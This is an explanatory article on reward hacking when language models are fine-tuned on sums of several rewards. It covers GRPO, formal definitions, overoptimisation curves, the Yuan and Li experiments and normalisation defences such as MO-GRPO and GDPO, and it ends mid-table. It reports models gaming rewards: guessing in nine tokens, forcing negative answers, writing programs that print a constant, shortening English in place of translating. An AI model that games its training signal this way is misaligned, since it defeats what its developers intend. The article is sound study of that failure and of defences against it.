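# Defences against reward hacking when language models are trained on several rewards, and when they fail

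## What is reward hacking when a model is trained on several rewards?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which the training score goes up while the performance that the designers want goes down. In language models the risk comes with fine-tuning, when developers train a model that already writes fluent text, by trial and error, to give responses that score well. The score may come from a single source, but increasingly it is a sum of rewards for things like a correct answer, the right format and brevity, perhaps with a learned estimate of how much people would like the response. Such a sum can rise while the model gets worse at its task, even when every reward in it measures something worth having. Most of the direct evidence on this last point comes from fairly small studies, released as preprints in 2025 and 2026, on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

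### One round of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a training loop with four steps. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the model samples a response. A scoring procedure then assigns the whole response one number, called the reward. Finally, an update changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Since even a long response gets only one number, anything that number leaves out has no influence on the update.

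Rewards come from three main sources. A rule-based check is an ordinary program that compares a final answer with the known solution, runs unit tests on code, or looks for required tags. A learned reward model is a neural network that scores responses, having been trained on pairs of responses with the better one marked. A model judge is another language model that grades the response, often against a rubric. Lambert gives an example rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts. Its ten items are a mix of hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles such as clarity.

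Reward models, model judges and rule-based checks all fall short of what designers want, in different ways. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model reduces many people's varied judgements to one scale and picks up surface features that tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone. A model judge passes on its own blind spots. Rule-based checks are narrow, although they look objective. A lucky guess with an invented justification earns as much as a sound derivation if both end in the right number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while those from AI models have low noise and high bias.

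Developers use several rewards partly because a single reward is narrow. A correctness check gives a correct ten-line solution and a correct ten-page one the same mark, so a developer who cares about computing cost adds a reward for length, and one whose software has to extract the answer adds a reward for format. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) train models in three such settings: mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length; question answering with citations, scored by automatic evaluators; and open-ended conversation, scored by learned reward models.

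Each separate signal is a reward channel. The channel for the task itself, such as correctness, carries the primary reward, and channels for secondary properties such as brevity carry auxiliary rewards. The list of values that one response earns is its reward profile, for example (correct 0, format 1, length 1). Since the update needs one number, some aggregation rule has to turn the profile into it, and the usual rule is a weighted sum:

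$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the values on the $K$ channels, and $w_1$ to $w_K$ are weights, which developers commonly set before training and don't change.

### From scores to updates

A total of 2 means little by itself. On an easy problem it may be a poor result and on a hard one an excellent result, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the comparison from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model samples a group of responses, 64 per question in that paper, and each response receives an advantage, which says how much better it scored than its group:

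$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, $\bar R$ is the average total in its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those totals. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose a model gives four responses to a maths problem, and three channels each score every response 0 or 1, with all weights equal to 1.

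| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Total R | R minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |

The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The update pushes the model towards A and away from D. It treats B and C alike, although B solved the problem and C did not.

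Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. In a group with totals 3, 3, 3 and 2, the last response is only 0.75 below the mean, but the standard deviation is 0.43, so its advantage is −1.73. Training pushes the model away from this response harder than from D, which fell further below its group's mean. The variant Dr.GRPO leaves out the division and uses the plain difference from the mean. Lambert notes that this has a drawback on hard problems. If one response in eight is correct and correctness is the only reward, that response has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it, so leaving out the division weakens the push towards a rare success, which may be exactly what the model should learn from.

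Three more methods recur in the experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, compares rewards with an estimate of the expected reward from a second network. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't need that network. The KL penalty, which uses Kullback and Leibler's measure of how far two probability distributions differ, penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any of the model's parameters.

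### A definition

The true reward is what the designers want, and the training signal only approximates it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how the two can come apart. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average training reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

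$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $\pi$ is the model before some stretch of training and $\pi'$ is the model after it, the training reward has gone up and the true reward has gone down.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A training reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe in this small example, because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Leaving parts out is harmless as long as their combined value is no more than that of the least valuable part the reward includes.

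That condition is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is considered, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. So almost any imperfect reward is hackable in their sense. But they assume nothing about the path that training takes, so a bad pair of policies may exist without any training run moving from one to the other.

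In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues give a later definition, which applies to training rewards that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising such a reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The two definitions can classify the same run differently. Suppose true performance rises from 20 to 60 and then falls to 40 while the training reward climbs throughout. The fall from 60 to 40 is hacking by the opposite-orders test, but the run as a whole is not hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because true performance ended above where it started. The opposite-orders test is more useful for judging defences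 because it detects the loss from 60 to 40.

### The curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found runs of roughly that shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured how far a developer can push a learned reward before quality suffers. Checking quality with human raters at every point would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. A model in this role is now called a gold reward model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, using PPO and best-of-n, and tracked how the gold score changed.

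The small models' scores kept climbing. The gold score climbed with them for a while, reached a peak and fell. This is overoptimisation: optimising a learned reward past the point where it still tracks the true one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the gold scores fitted two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

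The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and depend on, among other things, the size of the small reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held up when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparison data gave higher gold scores. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so it worked like stopping the run early. This result could be sensitive to the experiment's settings.

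The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, tested one reward at a time, and used a neural network as the true reward. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022) that makes the last limitation a little less worrying. They split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of them. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

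### Three sources of failure

Gao and colleagues work through a case that helps to narrow down why the gold score fell instead of levelling off. In this case, the training reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for a high training reward then selects partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the training reward is a gain in the true reward, so the true reward still rises whenever the training reward does. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain why the gold score peaked and then declined.

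A noisy reward channel gives scores scattered around the right value, which mostly wastes training effort. A wrong channel errs in a consistent direction, and optimisation pushes the model in that direction. A reward model is wrong in this sense if it scores longer answers higher regardless of content, or if repeating certain rare tokens raises the score, a quirk Lambert describes. Noisy and wrong channels are not always easy to separate in practice, because a learned reward model may be merely noisy on responses like those in its training data but badly wrong on the unusual ones that hard optimisation finds.

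Reward hacking can also occur when every channel is sound but the channels are combined badly. The cleaning robot is an example if we treat each room as a channel. Suppose the owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 3, but the training reward gives 1 for each. Every room does need cleaning, and no channel gives false information; only the relative weights are wrong. The robot scores higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom than by cleaning the kitchen alone, though the owner would prefer the kitchen. Yuan and colleagues describe a less obvious version, in which the sum does rank the best response highest but training settles on whichever rewards are easiest to earn. They call the general problem aggregation-induced reward hacking.

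The proposed defences address different failures, and four of them address bad combination. Per-reward normalisation standardises each channel within the group before adding the channels up. Reweighting changes the channels' weights, either once or continually during training. Conservative combination scores a response largely by its weakest channels, so that neat formatting cannot make up for a wrong answer. Gating gives an auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the primary one. Reward-model ensembles, in which several models estimate the same quantity, address noise. They can expose errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that all the models share. Constraints limit individual rewards. They keep one sound channel from crowding out another, and they stop the optimisation of a learned channel before it reaches the region where that channel is wrong, but they do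 not correct the channel itself.

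## Why can a sum of sound rewards train the wrong behaviour?

A summed reward doesn't show which rewards a response earned, and some rewards are much easier to earn than others. Yuan and colleagues describe how these two facts combine during training to displace correct answers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simple mathematical model, the model being trained ends up favouring the more reliable reward even if it starts out favouring the task.

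### How correct answers become rare

Responses with different reward profiles can have the same total, which Yuan and colleagues call profile aliasing. In the earlier four-response example, B and C had the same total, although only B was correct. GRPO's standardisation can also give the same advantages to groups with different totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that two responses with totals of 0 and 1 get the same pair of advantages as two responses with totals of 0 and 2, although a total of 2 means that the better response earned both rewards.

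Aliasing loses information, but the bias towards particular channels comes from differences in how hard they are to learn. A model can learn to put its answer inside the right tags much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems, so the early gains in the total come mostly from format and length. Responses that score 1 for format and length but 0 for correctness then become common, and training has fewer and fewer correct responses to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in.

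In their diagnostic run in mathematics, this happened between steps 35 and 40 of training. The summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the sum, which came from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Responses also became much shorter.

Recovery is hard because the model produces very few correct responses to learn from. The training program sampled eight responses per prompt. If every prompt had the same chance of a correct response, about 9% of groups would contain no correct response at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% at an accuracy of 0.090. The real shares were probably higher, because failures cluster on the hard prompts. In a group without a correct response, correctness has no effect on the advantages, so the update depends only on format and length. The sum still gives a correct, well-formatted answer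 a higher reward than a shortcut, and when one response at (1, 1, 1) appears among seven at (0, 1, 1), GRPO pushes the model strongly towards it.

The length reward in this experiment gave full credit to any response of up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), then fell to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped. A response that reaches that limit loses the length reward, loses the format reward because it has no closing tags, and usually has no final answer either. It therefore usually scores 0, while a quick guess inside the right tags scores 2 for length and format. Writing very little was a safe way to get both auxiliary rewards, even though a careful solution of 2,000 tokens could have received all three rewards.

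After training with equally weighted rewards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's format compliance had risen from 25.6% to 94.4%, but its average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar shortcut in question answering with citations. The answer to one question was "Rob Davies", which appeared in the passages given to the model. The model cited the right document and wrote fluently about the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name. On ELI5, a dataset of questions that need long answers, training with equally weighted rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. On another dataset, ASQA, both scores rose.

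Equal weights did not always hurt performance. DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. Qwen3-4B, trained with PPO instead of GRPO, ended at 54.3%, close to where it started. In open-ended conversation, where learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, all three improved. These figures come from single runs, so a repeat could give a noticeably different drop, or perhaps a different pattern.

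Yuan and colleagues describe the shortcut as a local optimum, which implies that training missed a policy with a higher total. Their question-answering results fit that description, but their mathematics results cast some doubt on it. In question answering, changing the weights during training improved Llama-3.1-8B's correctness and citations on both datasets compared with equal weights, so a higher total was within reach. In mathematics, changing the weights gave Qwen3-4B much higher accuracy but lower format and length scores, and its average over the three was 66.8, against 75.4 with equal weights. Finding the optimum of the plain sum would not have helped in that case, because the less accurate model had the higher sum.

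### A model in which the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues analyse such a case, with a single prompt, three actions, and two reward channels, primary and auxiliary, that each give 0 or 1. The null action, $a_0$, earns nothing. The auxiliary-favouring action, $a_1$, always earns the auxiliary reward, as a short guess would earn a reward for brevity. The primary-favouring action, $a_2$, is a real attempt at the task.

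Two numbers determine the outcomes. Compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, which is the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that a real attempt earns the primary reward, leaving aside the cases where it earns both. The last two columns of the table use $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

| Rewards earned | Chance under $a_1$ | Chance under $a_2$ | $a_1$, example | $a_2$, example |
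|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Primary only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | 0.81 |
| Auxiliary only | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ | 0 | 0.09 |

Suppose the training reward is the average of the two channels, $(R_P + R_A)/2$, where $R_P$ is the primary reward and $R_A$ the auxiliary one. The expected training rewards are

$$a_1:\; 0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.5 = 0.55 \qquad\qquad a_2:\; 0.10 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.505$$

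Now suppose that the designers care mostly about the task, and that their true reward is $0.9R_P + 0.1R_A$. The expected true rewards are

$$a_1:\; 0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.1 = 0.19 \qquad\qquad a_2:\; 0.10 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0.9 \approx 0.83$$

A real attempt solves the problem 91% of the time but scores lower in training than a guess, because the attempt sometimes earns nothing while the guess always earns at least one reward. Guessing scores 0.045 higher in training, but its true reward is 0.64 lower.

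The result holds for many rules besides the average. Li and colleagues call an aggregation rule $f$ symmetric if swapping the values of the channels leaves the result unchanged, so that earning only the primary reward counts for as much as earning only the auxiliary one. For any such rule, the gap in expected training reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{a_2}[f] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

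This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1 and the rule scores earning one reward above earning none. The paper's first theorem shows that if the rule also never scores earning both rewards below earning one, GRPO drives the probability of $a_1$ to 1 from any starting point.

We can compare the two actions by letting the same random draw decide the rewards of both. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, $a_1$ always earns one reward, while $a_2$ earns one with probability $\rho$ and nothing the rest of the time. So $a_1$ never earns less than $a_2$ and sometimes earns more. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so $a_1$ has a higher average advantage than $a_2$, whatever the mix of other responses in the group.

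A higher average advantage does not produce an immediate takeover, though. The average change in an action's logit, the number that sets its probability, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_j] = \alpha\,\pi_j\,m_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\pi_j$ is the current probability of the action and $m_j$ is its average advantage. An action that the model often samples can therefore pull ahead for a while with a smaller advantage. Li and colleagues start one calculation with probabilities of 0.5 for $a_0$, 0.05 for $a_1$ and 0.45 for $a_2$. The real attempt gains at first, since almost all of its competition comes from responses that earn nothing. Once $a_0$ has nearly disappeared, only $a_1$ and $a_2$ are left to compare. Advantages average out to zero, so the action with the higher one, $a_1$, must now be above zero and $a_2$ below it. With groups of eight and a step size of 0.1, GRPO gives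 $a_1$ a probability of 99% after about 10,000 updates. The true reward rises during the early phase and then falls towards 0.19, much like the gold scores in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, although no channel here contains an error.

The theorem also covers Dr.GRPO, because its advantage is just a response's reward minus the group mean, which still rises with that reward. From the same starting point, the takeover takes about 22,000 updates.

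Whether the takeover counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If the designers care only about the primary reward, the takeover is hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the true reward is $w_P R_P + w_A R_A$, with more weight on the primary reward, the loss from switching to $a_1$ is $(1-\eta)(\rho w_P - w_A)$, so the takeover is hacking only if $\rho w_P > w_A$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $\rho$ must be above about 0.11. On a problem where $\rho$ is 0.05, a short guess has a true reward of 0.19 and a real attempt has 0.14, so by the designers' standard the model should guess.

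The proof covers only two rewards, both binary. It follows the average update at each step, whereas real training samples a few responses and fluctuates around that average. It also leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits the size of updates. The result describes the limit of endless training, which can take very many updates to approach. In a calculation from one starting point with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $a_1$ takes about a million updates to reach 99%.

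Keeping $\eta$ and $\rho$ fixed is probably a bigger simplification. In the three-action model, training can only shift probability between guessing and trying. It can't make the attempts better, which is the reason for training on correctness. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the advantage of guessing shrinks towards zero, and at exactly 1 whichever of the two actions started with the higher probability wins. A real language model might also learn to solve problems correctly and briefly, which would earn a higher total reward than either $a_1$ or $a_2$. The theorem assumes that the model's skills stay fixed, and only experiments can show whether they improve fast enough to change which behaviour wins.

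### Li and colleagues' experiments

Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and added runs on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The primary reward is always correctness, which means matching the known answer in mathematics and passing every test in programming. The mathematics problems for the Qwen models come from the hard part of the Big-Math dataset, and the Llama models get an easier selection. For programming, Li and colleagues built DeepCoder-RT, which has 3,741 training problems and 185 held-out ones. They added a test with a large input to each problem and kept only those where a human-written solution takes at least 10 milliseconds on that input.

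They paired correctness with four auxiliary rewards, one at a time:

| Setting | The auxiliary reward pays 1 if | Can a correct response earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | the response has fewer than 200 tokens | On some problems |
| Correct and negative | the final answer is below zero | Only if the right answer is negative, about 5% of problems |
| Correct and fast | the program runs in under 60 ms | On some problems |
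| Correct and no-op | the program runs in under 3 ms | No |

The brevity threshold is 128 tokens for the Llama models and 512 for the 30B model. Every run lasts 500 updates. Within each comparison, all runs use the same base model and data, and a reference run trains on correctness alone. The main measure is pass@4 on held-out problems, and Li and colleagues estimate the noise in their held-out scores at about ±0.02. They trained models with the additive rule, $(R_P + R_A)/2$, using both GRPO and Dr.GRPO.

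| Setting | Model | Before training | Correctness only | Additive, GRPO | Additive, Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.174 |
| Brief | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| Negative | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Negative | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Fast | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.132 |
| Fast | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.391 |
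| No-op | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| No-op | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.075 |

The additive rule did far worse than correctness alone in all eight rows. Under the brevity reward, the responses of both GRPO-trained models shrank to an average of nine tokens. When asked for the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, the 1.7B model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the one trained with the additive rule wrote only "1". In the negative setting, almost all final answers became negative. In the programming settings, the programs shown as examples print a constant without reading their input.

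The brevity run with the 4B model counts as hacking under one of the two definitions but not the other. Additive training produced a guessing model: 20.7% of its single responses are correct and all are short, so the two rewards average 0.60. After training on correctness alone, 50.3% are correct and 19.9% are short, an average of 0.35. If correctness is the true reward, it ranks the two models in the opposite order to the sum, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking differently, and the run would not count there because the additive model still solves more problems than the untrained one. Li and colleagues' own remedy, which rewards brevity only when the answer is right, produced a model that averages 0.57 on the two rewards, slightly below the guessing model's 0.60.

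### How far the results can be trusted

These Qwen models score low before training, likely because of a limit on response length described in the appendix. In mathematics, Li and colleagues cut off the 1.7B and 4B models' responses at 512 tokens. The untrained models' responses average 479 and 497 tokens, so many must have hit the limit, probably before reaching an answer. When Li and colleagues tested the 30B model with the same limit, 92% of its responses were cut off and accuracy was 5.0%. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased accuracy to 54.4%. A tight limit makes real attempts fail more often but doesn't affect a nine-token guess. In the three-action model, this lowers $\rho$, which favours the predicted failure.

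The token limit can't be the whole explanation, because the programming runs allowed 4,096 tokens and still ended with lower scores than the untrained models. The negative setting also gave severe results at higher limits. The Llama models had 1,024 tokens, and under the additive rule with GRPO, the 3B model's pass@4 fell from 0.811 before training to 0.081, and the 8B model's fell from 0.873 to 0.075. The 30B model, with 4,096 tokens, stayed close to its reference for most of training, but then its accuracy dropped to 0.044.

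A reward for negative answers is hardly sound. Li and colleagues included it to imitate a flaw in a grader, and the no-op reward goes only to programs that do not work. The brevity and speed settings are the most relevant to the claim that sound rewards can combine badly, but the brevity results are milder when the model has more room. The 30B model collapsed to nine-token answers early in training, recovered, and then oscillated. It ended at an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 for its reference. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within the 128-token threshold and kept an accuracy of roughly 0.6, compared with 0.766 for its reference, but Llama-3.2-3B collapsed to bare guesses.

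Chance may have played a part in these differences. One of the rival rules that Li and colleagues tested gives each response the same advantage as the additive rule when rewards are binary. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B with the brevity reward, the run with this rule collapsed to bare guesses while the additive run did not. If the runs had no other differences, random variation in sampling determined whether training produced a usable model.

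All the auxiliary rewards are synthetic, and the brevity reward is harsher than many developers would choose. After training on correctness alone, the two smaller Qwen models write solutions averaging 328 and 310 tokens, so a typical solution must become over a third shorter to earn any brevity reward. Li and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the rival methods, which matters for their ranking of those methods against their own, but much less for the additive rule because it is simple to implement. Adding a light KL penalty to the additive rule did not prevent the collapse on the Qwen models, and a strong penalty kept them from learning.

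A more basic objection is that a brevity reward isn't sound if it also rewards short wrong answers, since nobody wants a wrong answer more because it is short. On this view, combining the rewards only exposes a fault already in the brevity reward. But both Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues call a reward legitimate or meaningful if it measures a real and desirable property, and brevity meets that standard. The objection is still useful for identifying the problem, which is that one reward depends on the other. Brevity has value only when the answer is right, and a plain sum cannot express that.

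### Evidence from other groups

*GDPO* comes closest to an independent replication. When Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a model with GRPO on the sum of an accuracy reward and a length reward, correctness improved at first but began to decline after about 400 steps. They call this a partial collapse, so it was less severe than the guessing in Li and colleagues' runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports the same weakness in an agent that searches for information. Under a linear sum, the agent earned auxiliary rewards for properties such as low cost and grounding in sources even when its answers were wrong.

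Other experiments show that a length reward can fail without producing short guesses. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward for all answers with one for correct answers only. Applying the reward to all answers gave lower accuracy, as the theory would suggest, but also longer responses. The paper's explanation is that a short wrong answer and a long correct one end up with similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise found, with Qwen3 models, that training for short responses can make them longer. Aliasing between different profiles therefore seems to be a more general problem than the collapse that the three-action model predicts.

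Some pressure towards brevity may improve accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. A model whose reasoning starts out longer than that could therefore become more accurate as its reasoning gets shorter. The effect of auxiliary rewards also varies by task. When Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) removed them from a mixed training run in *CONCUR*, the mathematics score rose by 7.9 points and the writing score fell by 5.3.

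## Does normalising each reward separately prevent reward hacking?

A reward can dominate a sum because it is easy to earn or because its scores vary widely between responses. Normalising each reward separately fixes the second problem by putting the rewards on the same scale before adding them. Two methods that do this, MO-GRPO and GDPO, mostly did better than GRPO on a plain sum in their inventors' experiments. But normalisation gives rewards equal influence whether or not they should have it, and Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO did almost nothing to stop an easy reward from displacing correct answers.

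### Why the most variable reward dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a channel's influence by how closely its scores correlate with the advantages that training uses. For GRPO on a plain sum with very large groups, they derive

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of channel $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of the channel's covariances with the other channels. If the channels are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. With two uncorrelated channels whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first channel then has almost no influence on training compared with the second.

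Large gaps like this usually come from differences in scale. In a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. Two rewards that are both 0 or 1 have much closer standard deviations before normalisation. If a share $p$ of responses earns such a reward, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of them earn it and 0.33 when one in eight does.

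MO-GRPO standardises each channel first and then adds:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_{i,j} - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is response $j$'s score on channel $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The correlation between a channel and the advantage becomes

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

$Z_i$ is the sum of channel $i$'s correlations with the other channels, and $Y$ is the sum of correlations over all pairs, counting each pair twice. If the channels are uncorrelated, both are zero and each channel's correlation with the summed reward is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two channels and 0.58 for three.

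When each reward is standardised separately, multiplying one by ten or adding a constant to it has no effect. This helps with learned reward models, whose scales are often arbitrary. Any weight applied to a reward before standardisation also cancels out, so a developer who wants unequal weights has to apply them afterwards.

### Experiments with MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues began with a simulation in which a small network repeatedly chooses among 50 actions. Each action has a hidden quality, and three rewards measure it with random noise, whose standard deviation is 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first, so the two are negatively correlated. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO improved all three rewards, while GRPO and Dr.GRPO learned the two less variable ones slowly or not at all. This was an easy test for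 normalisation because the rewards did not really conflict. All three favour the same action on average, and the dominant one varies so much only because it is noisy.

In the translation experiments, the rewards do conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese, and two of them to translate into Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy, and the other was an automatic readability score. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score in Japanese rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it only shortened the English sentence and received a readability score of 0.99. With MO-GRPO, the same model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 on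 BLEURT.

As a check separate from the two rewards, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
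| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |

MO-GRPO has the best result in every row, but the reason is uncertain. For Qwen in Japanese, BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time, so the two rewards barely reflected whatever the judge liked.

The readability reward was also faulty, since it gave English text nearly full marks as readable Japanese. Normalisation reduced this reward's influence but did not correct the error. The influence fell because readability scores happened to vary more than BLEURT scores. If they had varied less, normalisation would have increased it.

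### How GDPO works

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Like MO-GRPO, it scores each response in a group on every channel and standardises each channel within the group. It then multiplies the standardised values by the developer's weights and adds them up. The last step standardises these sums again, this time across the whole batch, meaning all the responses to all the prompts in one update:

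$$A_j = w_1 A_j^{(1)} + \dots + w_K A_j^{(K)} \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_j = \frac{A_j - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

where $A_j^{(k)}$ is response $j$'s standardised score on channel $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge. It does not change how the responses compare with each other. Standardised values average zero in every group, so the batch mean is already zero and the step only divides everything by the same number.

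Liu and colleagues' two-response example shows the benefit. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Separate normalisation gives −1 and +1 for totals of 0 and 1, where only one channel varies. For totals of 0 and 2, each channel contributes −1 and +1, which adds up to −2 and +2. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the sample standard deviation, but the ratio is the same.)

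They also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more than GRPO or Dr.GRPO. More distinctions are only useful if they point the right way, though. The four responses from the example in the first section show how they can go wrong:

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | GRPO advantage | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
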